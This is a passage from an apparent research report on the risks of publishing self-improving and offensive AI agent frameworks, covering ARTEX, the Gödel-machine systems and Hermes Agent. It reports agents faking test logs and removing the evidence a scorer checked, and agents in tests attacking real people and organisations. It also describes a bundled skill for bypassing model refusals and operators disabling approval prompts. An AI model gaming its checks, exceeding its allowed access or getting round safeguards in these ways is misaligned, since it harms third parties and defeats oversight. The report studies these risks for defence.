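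The eight-day figure is probably an underestimate, because the data ended on 24 November. A console that first appeared on 20 November could be recorded as online for at most five days, even if it kept running afterwards, and more than a thousand consoles first appeared in that last week. Even so, 1,458 of the 8,427 consoles had lasted 30 days or more, which suggests that many people were using ARTEX regularly.

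All these problems inflate the counts as a measure of attackers, but hidden servers have the opposite effect. No scan will find a console if a careful attacker lets only certain addresses connect to it or keeps it off the internet. Censys had the same difficulty with OpenClaw. The icon search also misses any fork whose developer has changed the icon. The counts are therefore most informative about careless users and probably miss the most capable attackers.

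Counts made with the same method can still show change over time, but the result depends heavily on the starting date. The NCSC reported that the number of reachable attack agents had "almost doubled" since October. The ARTEX figures imply a much bigger rise from the beginning of October, when fewer than 831 consoles had ever appeared. The figures could fit a doubling from late October, or the NCSC may have included other tools that grew more slowly.

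Honeypots could help separate attackers from everyone else. If an address with a console also attacks a decoy, its owner is very likely hostile, or at least careless about permission. Shadowserver runs both honeypots and scans, so it is well placed to make this comparison. The result would be a minimum count of attackers, because ARTEX agents can attack through other addresses and replace blocked ones within minutes.

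### Did the removal fail?

Removing ARTEX from GitHub did not stop it from spreading. The Hacker News suggests that the removal even helped it spread, which is possible but seems doubtful given the article's own numbers.

They show that 831 consoles had appeared before the removal. Fewer than 10 new ones appeared each week in August, and if June and July were no busier, at most about 130 appeared all summer. The remaining 700 must have appeared between the start of September and 8 October, at an average of at least 130 a week. The weekly number had therefore grown more than tenfold while the original was still online. It grew at most another tenfold after the removal. A tool spreading this fast might well have reached 1,000 new consoles a week without any removal.

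Publicity may well have caused the surge in forks. Security companies were writing about ARTEX before its developer withdrew it, and coverage increased in the following weeks. On 20 November, a week after the FBI's warning and four days after Google's second report, the English translation was gaining a fork about every two minutes. A full day at that rate would produce about 720 forks, roughly a tenth of the 6,900 it had by 24 November. The developer had withdrawn ARTEX six weeks earlier, so the withdrawal is very unlikely to have caused that surge.

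Forks are a poor measure of use, though, because making one takes a single click. The number of new consoles stayed between 900 and 1,300 a week throughout, with no comparable surge. If publicity drove people to install ARTEX, most of its effect had come by mid-October.

The English translation seems to have mattered less than its popularity suggests. Among consoles with a readable title, 80% had a Chinese interface, 19% an English one and about 1% a Korean one. If the remaining consoles were similar, about a fifth of all consoles used the English version. Most of the growth came from Chinese-language copies, which people could already make before the developer deleted the original.

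The removal might have had some effect on ARTEX's growth, which was more than tenfold between August and early October but stopped almost immediately afterwards. Losing the official source and its updates may have put off some new users, or most people who wanted ARTEX may already have had it.

Comparing ARTEX with similar frameworks that stayed online would help show whether its removal affected its spread. Intezer's researchers have already counted several of these with the same icon method over the same period. Suppose new ARTEX consoles rose eightfold after 8 October. If new PentAGI and CAIRN consoles also rose about eightfold, general interest in such tools would explain the increase, and the removal would have made little difference. If the others only doubled, something specific to ARTEX would explain the rest. That could be the removal or much heavier press coverage, so the comparison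 should include how much coverage each tool received. It should also check whether users moved from one framework to another.

Daily figures would also help. A rise on 8 or 9 October would suggest that people rushed to save and install a disappearing tool, while rises after major news reports would suggest that publicity was the cause. But the number of consoles is only an indirect measure of harm. A removal would be a success if it reduced the number of victims, even if the consoles stayed in place, and nobody has published the figures needed to check this.

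Withdrawal also has drawbacks for defenders. ARTEX no longer has an official version to which its developer could add a permission check, a spending limit or an identifying mark. The security company ReversingLabs analysed 184 builds from 11 forks, and a defender who writes a rule to detect one fork may miss another. Some forks would have appeared anyway, since anyone can fork an open project, but the removal left users with only forks.

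Autumn-27's withdrawal of the tool is understandable, because continuing to improve it would have helped the attackers too. But the useful time to decide was before release. Developers deciding whether to publish a framework should not count on later withdrawal as a safeguard, because copies will probably be beyond their control by the time of the first serious misuse.

ThreatBook's withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI is a second test under somewhat different conditions. A company owned the project, the announcement came about seven weeks after the ARTEX removal, and there were at most a few thousand forks when they could last be counted. If Intezer or Shadowserver publishes weekly counts for both tools into 2027, those counts should show whether CyberStrikeAI follows the same course as ARTEX.

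## Self-improving agent frameworks: how they work and who runs them

Most published self-improving frameworks are research prototypes that few people seem to run. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, is the big exception. It became one of the most popular open agents within months of its February 2026 release. Attackers have used it in at least two campaigns, but there is no evidence that its ability to improve itself helped them.

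### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2003. Nobody can prove this about most changes to a real agent, so the Darwin version tests them instead. It keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one. Each new agent in the runs by Zhang and colleagues came about like this:

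1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a feature request to a programmer.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the best agents go on to another 140.
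5. If the new agent works, the program adds it to the archive. Otherwise, the program discards it.

A new agent doesn't have to beat its parent to stay in the archive. This matters because some useful changes lower the score at first. The line of agents that led to the best one on SWE-bench had two such dips, in rounds 4 and 56.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working children. If an agent solves a share *α* of its tasks and has *n* working children, its weight in the draw is

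1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so the program is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. Every working agent has some chance of being picked.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts switched off. When the original agent wrote all the changes, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, one bad change made later improvements harder.

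The agents had no access to the hidden tests that decide whether a task is solved, but o1 did, so it could have passed the answers to them. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

### Cost, and two successors

One run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000. Testing a single agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing probably accounted for most of the total. Testing an agent on 60 tasks from Polyglot, a set of shorter exercises in several programming languages, cost about $5 with a cheaper model. The Polyglot run still raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

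Two later systems try to get more from each test. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* chooses which agents to modify by estimating how well their descendants will perform, because an agent that programs well does not always make good changes to itself. It reports better results than earlier systems with less processor time.

The earlier systems based each change to an agent on a single failure. The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can also compare one agent's work on two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. Suppose one agent runs a program before editing it and so fixes a bug that another agent missed. The second agent can study both records and add that step to its own code.

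They argue mathematically that comparison narrows the list of suspected faults. If an editor picks a suspect at random and repairs a real fault with probability *s*, its chance of a useful change is *s* times the share of suspects that are real faults. With five suspects and one real fault, that chance is *s*/5, and it rises to *s*/2 if a second failure rules out three suspects. This assumes that the comparison keeps the real fault on the list, but a language model reading logs may well rule it out.

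Mendel ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model. On about 60 Polyglot tasks, its score rose from 51% to 93%, while Huxley reached 78% with the same number of tests. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, Mendel's score rose from 68% to 78%, while Huxley reached 73%. The SWE-bench gap is only three tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget allowed few repeat runs, so it could easily be chance. The Polyglot gap, about nine tasks, is more convincing.

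The Polyglot run took 40 hours on eight H100 processors. At, say, $3 per processor-hour, that would be just under $1,000.

### Do the gains carry over?

Gains from improving the scaffold mostly carry over to other models, as the Darwin agent's did. Liu and colleagues took the scaffold that Mendel had developed on SWE-bench with the Qwen model and ran it with two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 50% to 67%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45% to 75%.

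The second gain is three times as large as the one on the original model, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro started far behind the much smaller Qwen model, probably because the starting scaffold held it back. The Darwin agent seems to have had a similar problem, since its starting version scored no better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older Claude 3.5. Part of each gain may therefore come from fixing problems that a well-made scaffold would not have had.

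Improvements carry over less reliably to other kinds of task. The Darwin agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, but the one developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, Mendel's Polyglot scaffold raised the score from 17% to 27%, while Huxley's lowered it to 13%. A team that tests its framework on one benchmark with one model therefore gets only a rough idea of what other users can do with it.

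### What a framework can change

Ren and colleagues point out that changing the model is slower than changing the scaffold, but it can help with many kinds of task. Scaffold changes are easier to undo and range from rewording a prompt to rewriting the whole scaffold. Runnable code is public for most of this range.

Some systems improve a solution but leave the agent unchanged, so they don't meet Ren and colleagues' definition of self-improvement. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, has language models rewrite a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Google did not publish the code, but others soon wrote open versions, such as OpenEvolve. Sakana AI, a Japanese company with co-authors on the Darwin paper, released a similar system called ShinkaEvolve. In autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a coding agent edits a small program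 that trains a language model, runs it for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the result is better. The loop in these systems is almost identical to the one in self-improving agents, and a user could point it at the agent's own code.

**Written instructions.** In *SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes descriptions of what each part of a program does, rebuilds the program from the descriptions alone, and corrects them wherever the rebuilt version fails its tests. Correcting one description often broke another part of the program, so the system keeps several versions and repairs the most basic parts first. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it reached a solve rate of 94.9%. The code is public.

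**Memory.** *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that practises with unfamiliar software and takes notes. One model sets the exercises, another attempts them, and the first checks the results. The notes then stay fixed during the real tasks. This code is also public.

The paper reports that open models using this method outperform GPT-6 Astra, but practice accounts for only part of the lead. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, the system scored 72.0% before practice and 79.0% after it, compared with 72.6% for Astra. On Agents' Last Exam, the system was ahead of Astra on partial credit before practice, which added about one point. However, Astra fully completed 35 of the 67 tasks there, one more than the new system. The agent practised with the real task in view, so the gains may be smaller on tasks it has not seen.

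**Skills.** Hermes Agent keeps its memory from one session to the next. When a procedure works, the agent can also save it as a "skill", a written set of instructions that it can follow later.

The Darwin, Huxley and Mendel machines and the agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns and colleagues, 2025) modify their whole scaffold, and all four are public. The Robeyns agent improved from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues call it the system most similar to theirs, except that it looks for immediate gains and does not explore weaker agents.

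**Weights.** In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each had six days to turn the same raw language model into a useful assistant. They chose the data and wrote the training code themselves. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, closed about three quarters of the gap between the raw model and the manufacturer's own assistant. In a second stage, the agents received people's votes on the answers and trained for three more days. Eight of the ten models then improved with users relative to the manufacturer's version. The agents trained a different model from the one they ran on, so this is one step short of an agent retraining itself. Huang and colleagues have published the trained models.

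The Darwin agent can't change how the program picks parents or manages the archive. HyperAgents, which is also public, partly removes this limit by letting the agent edit the procedure that produces its changes.

These differences affect how outsiders can track a framework. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* points out that safety reviews usually take place after a new model is trained, so they can miss a scaffold that changes between reviews (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026). For example, a check for retraining would have missed all of the Darwin agent's gains.

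Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also ask whether such improvement can keep accelerating. If quality has a maximum of 1 and an agent starts at 0.6, its later gains can't total more than 0.4, so they must eventually shrink. A frozen model probably sets such a maximum. But a rewritten scaffold might let the agent make changes it couldn't make before, so improvement could speed up for a while before leveling off. The researchers propose an experiment to test this but have not run it. For now, the possibility of a temporary speed-up is a plausible reason to review scaffold changes as well as new models.

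### The safeguards that ship

As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, users of the other research frameworks mostly get less protection than the developers had in their own experiments.

| Framework | Safeguards in the developers' own runs | What a new user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Sandbox, limited network access, time limits, monitoring | Docker in the set-up instructions, and a risk notice |
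| Mendel Gödel Machine | Containers with no network, read-only access to the host's files | Advice to keep the isolation |
| RSI Arena | A separate virtual machine for each agent, access keys stored elsewhere, enforced budgets, but open internet access | Trained models, without these controls |
| Hermes Agent | Not applicable, since it is made for everyday use | Approval prompts for dangerous commands, on by default but easy to switch off |

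Huxley also uses Docker, and its warning matches Darwin's. HyperAgents leaves users to set limits on memory and processor use. RSI Arena has the strongest budget control in the table. Its agents could reach models and processors only through a platform that charged every call and stopped any job that broke the limits. Each agent had 1,000 processor-hours and $300 for model calls. However, this control depends on a separate machine that the organisers ran, and someone working alone on a laptop has no equivalent.

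A safeguard can also look stronger than it is. The Darwin agent's prompt describes its command-line tool as having no internet access. This description may discourage the agent from trying to connect, but only the container's network settings can stop it.

The Mendel paper's ethics statement shows how much can depend on the user. Liu and colleagues describe good isolation in their own experiments, and warn that the same abilities could help people write malicious software or attack vulnerable systems "if isolation is removed". They intend the release for sandboxed research, discourage other uses, and ask users to keep the isolation. But the statement does not identify anything in the released code that would keep the isolation in place.

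Such code could prevent many accidents, though a hostile user could delete it. The developers could keep the code that starts the containers where the agent can't edit it, as Ganesan did with the scoring and the budget. The program could also refuse to start without a container, so that users couldn't skip it by mistake.

Network isolation is especially hard to preserve. Liu and colleagues ran their model on their own processors, but many users will prefer to pay for one over the internet, and a container with no network can't reach it. Those users must either set up a relay outside the container that passes on only messages to and from the model, or turn the network on. Unless the release includes such a relay, most will probably turn the network on.

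A reviewer can check all this in an afternoon. The first step is to install the framework on a spare computer without Docker and see whether it runs. The second is to install Docker and have the agent try to open a web page and to write a file outside its own folder. If the framework runs without Docker, or either attempt succeeds, the isolation described in the paper is not the default in the release.

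### Who runs them

The research frameworks have a modest following. On 23 August 2026, 15 months after the paper appeared, the Darwin repository had about 2,200 stars and only five recorded changes, so the developers have hardly updated it since publication. Its front page showed no licence, which leaves it unclear what others may legally do with the code.

Lee, a self-taught developer with no team or institution, has nonetheless published a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine as one part of a larger set of agents. There is no sign that it has caused harm. But it shows that one motivated person can already implement the method, so withholding another framework of the same kind would keep the method from very few people.

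Hermes Agent had more than 140,000 stars by July 2026, over 60 times as many as Darwin. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) reports that a search for Hermes control panels on the public internet returned 5,900 results from about a month of data. It also reports 575 files of agent output that anyone could open. The 5,900 results are recorded events, and one panel may account for several, although the paper describes the search as a census. Most of the panels' owners are probably ordinary users who left them exposed, as thousands did with OpenClaw.

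### Hermes Agent in hostile hands

The best-documented misuse of Hermes is a case reported by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 published its findings on 30 July 2026, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*. An operator in China had combined Hermes with a DeepSeek model and was sending it tasks through Telegram. The agent exposed the operation by starting a file server in the operator's home folder, which made the logs, access keys and target lists publicly accessible.

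In one session in May, the agent searched for servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84. It found one running a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack. The agent decided that Langflow was a poor target, compared ten families of software, and switched to n8n, a popular program for automating office work. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 n8n systems a search had found in China and probed about 40 of those. Three had vulnerable versions, but the attack needed a form that worked without a login, and the agent found none.

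All the confirmed damage came from attacks the operator carried out by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

Some descriptions of the case go further than the evidence. UT Austin RSOC writes that the operator sent one instruction and walked away. Unit 42 says only that it recovered no instructions after the first. Unit 42's own estimate that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting work in minutes seems too high. Even at an hour each, a person could have checked the 40 systems in a working week. The agent was still much faster, and it changed plans sensibly when an attack failed.

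Changing plans during a session is not self-improvement, though, because nothing about the agent changes permanently. If Hermes improved itself, it most likely did so through its collection of skills. Unit 42 lists three skills for attack work. One, for getting round a model's refusals, came with Hermes. The other two were custom-made, one for searching the internet for targets and one for a particular kind of break-in. Unit 42 attributes the custom skills to the operator and does not report that the agent wrote or improved any skill. It describes the whole set-up as designed to keep and reuse successful procedures, so self-improvement may have been planned, but it played no documented part in the attacks.

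The skill for getting around refusals matters to anyone preparing a release because the developers could have left it out. A capable attacker could find similar tricks elsewhere, but including them in the framework means users don't have to search for them.

OpenAI's controls had some effect. The company confirmed that its safeguards had blocked the operator's requests and that it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the operator towards DeepSeek. The operator used DeepSeek's own online service, so DeepSeek could also have closed the operator's account there.

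Unit 42 also says that Hermes has no built-in safety layer. This seems to conflict with Hermes's approval prompts and list of forbidden commands, but Unit 42 is probably referring to a different danger. The prompts and the list protect the user's own computer from the agent's mistakes, but do little to protect other people's servers from a user who wants to attack them.

The second case is more serious because the attackers got in. In July 2026, Hunt.io and Diachenko found three exposed folders on a server in Hong Kong, containing 585 files from an intrusion into Thailand's finance ministry that was still under way. The operator had switched off Hermes's approval prompts. Logs show that the agent looked for ways to gain more control over the ministry's machines and listed personnel records. The researchers found no evidence that the records had left the network and don't know how the attackers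 first broke in.

The Record reported that Hermes appeared to have orchestrated much of the operation. That may be right, but the agent's share of the work is hard to measure. The folder of agent results held five logs, and most of the other files were attack programs and scripts that a person could also have run. In the logs, the agent scanned machines and listed files, which an agent with no memory or skills could also have done.

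Self-improvement could still have helped in either case in ways the investigators could not see. They would need dated copies of an agent's skills and memory to see what it had changed and whether later attacks worked better. Hermes stores its skills and memory as it runs, so investigators may get that evidence if another operator leaves a server open.

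## What goes wrong when self-improving agents run without containment

Self-improving agents can become unsafe even when nobody attacks them. In experiments, agents that had practised only ordinary tasks later carried out harmful requests they would previously have refused. One agent got a perfect score by hiding its failures from the researchers' test. Restarting an agent does not undo changes it has saved, and later versions can inherit them.

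### Safety before and after self-improvement

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that drifts towards unintended or harmful results. The paper studies changes to four parts of an agent: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

In one test of memory, a coding agent worked through SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote notes on strategies that had helped. It then received 160 requests to write malicious software. It refused nearly all of them without the notes but only about half with the notes, although the model was the same. Perhaps any long block of coding advice in front of a request would have had some of this effect, but the risk to someone using the agent would remain.

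A program called AFlow rearranged the steps in an agent's workflow for 20 rounds to raise its score on short programming exercises. The winning workflow, which looked harmless, made three separate attempts at each task and combined them into one answer. But the combining step tended to favour the more detailed attempt, which could make the answer more harmful when the request was for malicious software.

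The table shows how both agents handled the 160 malicious requests.

| Part that changed | Response | Before | After | After a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Both remedies were short instructions. One was for the agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules, and the other was to pay attention to safety during the combining step. Each restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

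Memory can also go wrong suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent behaved well until about round 60. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began handing out refunds to get more high ratings. A single test after installation would not have revealed this problem.

The researchers also wrote misleading memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Given these memories, leading 2025 models made choices that harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, compared with none when they had no memory. These figures measure how readily a model follows a bad memory, not how often an agent would form one by itself.

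Changes to the model were more gradual. Every model that trained on its own generated data became less safe, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful, so filtering out harmful material would not have prevented the decline. An agent trained to use a computer stopped avoiding phishing websites. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original share.

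More recent evidence is less uniform. Huang and colleagues told ten AI agents to train the best assistant they could, without mentioning safety. Three of the resulting assistants gave more harmful help than the raw model they started from, and seven did not. Self-directed training therefore doesn't always make a model more harmful, but a team can't assume the result will be safe without deliberate attention to safety.

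The results for tools are the hardest to interpret. Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of similar tasks, so that an agent could write a tool for the first task and reuse it on the second, where security mattered more. The agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The study did not compare them with an agent that wrote a new program each time, which might have made the same mistakes. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the eight models tested, and it had the lowest unsafe rate.

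In about half of the unsafe cases, the tool had a vulnerability. In the rest, the agent used a sound tool carelessly, which scanning each new tool once would miss. Shao and colleagues propose a second check whenever the agent reuses a tool, but they have not tested it.

Agents were even worse at judging other people's code. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of them. Telling it to assess each project's safety first raised that to 69.0%, but nearly a third of the malicious projects still got through. A published framework should include this instruction by default because it is easy to add.

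### Agents that faked their results

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes how an agent sometimes wrote a fake log showing that tests had passed when it had never run them. The log then became part of the information the agent worked from, so it treated its untested changes as tested.

Zhang and colleagues tried to use self-improvement to stop this habit. They ran the system for 150 rounds and scored each new agent, up to a maximum of 2, on how well it avoided claiming tool use that never happened. One agent reached 1.67 by reducing the problem. Another reached 2.0 after only two changes to its ancestors' code, but it did so without solving the problem, by removing the evidence that the scoring program looked for. It had been instructed to leave that evidence alone.

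The researchers had already hidden the scoring code from the agents, because agents that could see the code cheated this way more often. They caught the cheating by reading the record that the system keeps of every change. Sakana AI says the cheating was easy to detect in this case, but more work is needed to prevent such attempts.

A user who kept only the scores would have chosen the wrong agent, because the agent that cheated scored 2.0 and the one that didn't scored 1.67. An automatic rule that keeps the best performer would have made the same choice and built later versions on the cheating agent. With only the scores saved, the user would also have had no earlier version to return to after discovering the problem.

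Shao and colleagues' checklist for running self-improving agents covers most of what such a user needs. It recommends a permanent log of every change, a tested way to restore an earlier version, and safety tests that each change must pass before it takes effect. The log should be stored where the agent can't edit it. Somebody also has to read it, which is tedious after 80 changes, so the automatic safety tests matter more as a run gets longer.

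This problem has probably grown since 2025. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that more capable models game their scores in more sophisticated ways. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Replacing the model in a framework with a newer one may therefore make the agent better at cheating as well as at programming.

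### Faults that survive a restart

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures that end with the session from failures that shape later versions of the agent. It compares two coding agents that both bypass a permission check. One does so once and saves nothing, while the other saves the workaround as a skill, gets a high score for it, and uses it again in later work.

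Suppose the owner of a small company uses a self-improving agent to free up space on a server:

1. **First generation.** The work keeps stalling because the owner has to confirm each deletion. The agent skips the confirmation, finishes the job, and saves the shorter procedure as a skill.
2. **Second generation.** The next version starts with this skill and frees more space per hour, so it gets a higher score and becomes the parent of further versions. It also rewrites its clean-up tool, now without the confirmation step.
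3. **Third generation.** A new version inherits the tool. It finds a folder of invoices that nobody has opened for a year and deletes it without asking.

If the first agent had skipped the confirmation without saving the procedure as a skill, restarting it would have fixed the problem. Once it had saved the skill, the owner could have fixed the problem by deleting the skill. By the third generation, deleting the skill no longer works because the tool contains the same shortcut. If every version produces three new ones, nine third-generation agents may have the fault, and the owner has to check all nine or go back to a version from before the skill was saved.

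The fault spread because the score counted only the space freed. Gong and colleagues recommend making security checks part of the selection. In this example, a version that deleted anything without confirmation would fail, however much space it freed.

That works only as long as the check stays sound. Gong and colleagues list six kinds of risk, including evaluator drift, in which the standard for judging new versions changes along with the agent. If a framework lets its agent revise the scoring, a fault can get into the scoring and make similar faults look like improvements. Ganesan prevents this by keeping the scoring out of the agent's reach, though a fixed score can also be wrong from the start.

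There is still little direct evidence that faults build up over many generations. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that many of the safety studies they draw on do not show this buildup. Shao and colleagues' measurements over 200 training steps come closest, but they follow a single model rather than a family of agents.

### Containment failures in expert hands

Isolation should limit the damage when an agent misbehaves, but even specialists sometimes set it up incorrectly. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

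In 10 of the runs, agents took action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs that used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

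The agents never tried to break out of the sandbox. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems as intended, but it couldn't protect anyone else because its design included an internet connection. The same would be true of a published framework whose users turn on the network so that the agent can reach its model.

The activity began on 25 July 2026, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. A hobbyist is unlikely to have similar monitoring, and might learn of the problem only from a complaint.

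Some of the agents' work also outlasted their runs. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. Starting an agent in a new sandbox therefore doesn't guarantee that it is isolated from earlier runs if an earlier agent could store things on the internet.

AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, an error in the task description led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

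In October, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines the model's part in what happened. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), describes simulated repeats of the test. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Asking an agent whether its plan is safe is therefore a poor substitute for restricting what it can reach.

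Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the agents to the real internet. Anthropic was most concerned about a case in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software.

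Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant records, and a fourth case, from January 2026, was not discovered until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic could look back seven months because it had kept the records, and many private users of a framework would not have kept theirs.

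In October 2026 Anthropic also reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The suspension suggests that instructions and after-the-fact monitoring had not been enough.

None of this shows how often a published self-improving framework would cause similar trouble. The incidents at AISI and Anthropic involved very capable models in test set-ups, with their usual protections off. But someone running a framework at home with an open-weight model may also give it internet access, with no provider's filters and nobody watching. AISI has found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match Mythos 5's hacking ability by early 2027, though it might be less inclined to go beyond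 its task.

### Do small gains mean small risks?

One objection is that today's frameworks are too limited for these problems to matter much. They usually run for a fixed number of rounds, most leave the model unchanged, and some barely improve. Ganesan's system, for example, rejected the only change to itself that it fully tested.

Other frameworks have greatly improved programming performance despite their limits. The scaffold from Liu and colleagues also brought DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 96.9% on Polyglot without changing the model.

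An agent can also become less safe without becoming more capable, so a team that watches only for a surge in ability can miss the danger. In the second stage of Huang and colleagues' experiment, the median assistant closed only another two percentage points of the gap to the manufacturer's version on ability tests. The assistant trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash fell back by 18 points, while its score for harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

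Capping the number of rounds doesn't help much either. The refusal rate of Shao and colleagues' coding agent fell by 45 percentage points after three rounds, and the Darwin agent that cheated was only two changes away from the original. A cap limits spending and the time faults have to spread, but it would have to be extremely low to prevent them.

### Harm outside the laboratory

The findings on misevolution and faked results come from laboratory tasks. The refunds went to simulated customers, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of malicious behaviour in the agents they generated. These experiments show that the faults can occur, but not how much damage they would do in everyday use.

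Most of the recorded harm outside the laboratory comes from tests of powerful models. Anthropic's four cases are examples, and so is an incident at OpenAI. According to TechSpot, OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and compromised accounts on four other services. Agents can evidently break into real systems without a hostile user directing them.

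There seems to be no published case of a self-improving framework harming outsiders because of a fault it developed by itself. This is only mildly reassuring, since few people run the research frameworks. Someone whose agent deletes the wrong folder will usually restore a backup and say nothing. Without a history of the agent's changes, they also couldn't tell an inherited fault from an ordinary mistake.

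## Estimating the marginal risk of a release

People can already break into computers, and AI agents already cause accidents. A team deciding whether to publish a framework needs to estimate how much its release would add to these risks. Nobody can measure this marginal risk in advance, but a team can break it into parts, estimate a range for each, and see which part most needs better evidence.

### Six steps for judging a release

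Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for judging the misuse risk of open-weight models. They try the steps on automated vulnerability detection:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and with what resources. Here, individual hackers, small groups or states would use it to find flaws.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had fuzzers and Metasploit, and they need only one flaw that works.
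3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, protect systems in several layers, and pay for bug reports.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated vulnerability detection with one.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. They expected AI to help here too, as it had already helped OSS-Fuzz reach more code.
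6. State the assumptions. Theirs were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. That was reasonable in February 2024, but the answer to step 4 is now out of date. Attackers have since used an agent to turn software updates into attacks, and the operator in Unit 42's case used a DeepSeek model to search for vulnerable servers. The assumptions in step 6 look weaker too, because many maintainers can't keep up with the flaws that defenders report.

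The steps are still useful for finding gaps in an argument. Kapoor and colleagues applied them to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They acknowledge that the steps can't settle a release decision, because the steps leave out the benefits of publishing and any dangers that nobody has thought of.

### How the US government used the idea

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, applied the same idea to open-weight models later in 2024. It named automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities as one of two public-safety risks to examine. In its *Background* chapter, NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, exceeds the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and comes from future releases rather than models already in circulation.

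The last condition matters most for a new agent framework. Hermes and the Darwin Gödel Machine are already public, so the marginal risk comes only from what the new framework adds to them.

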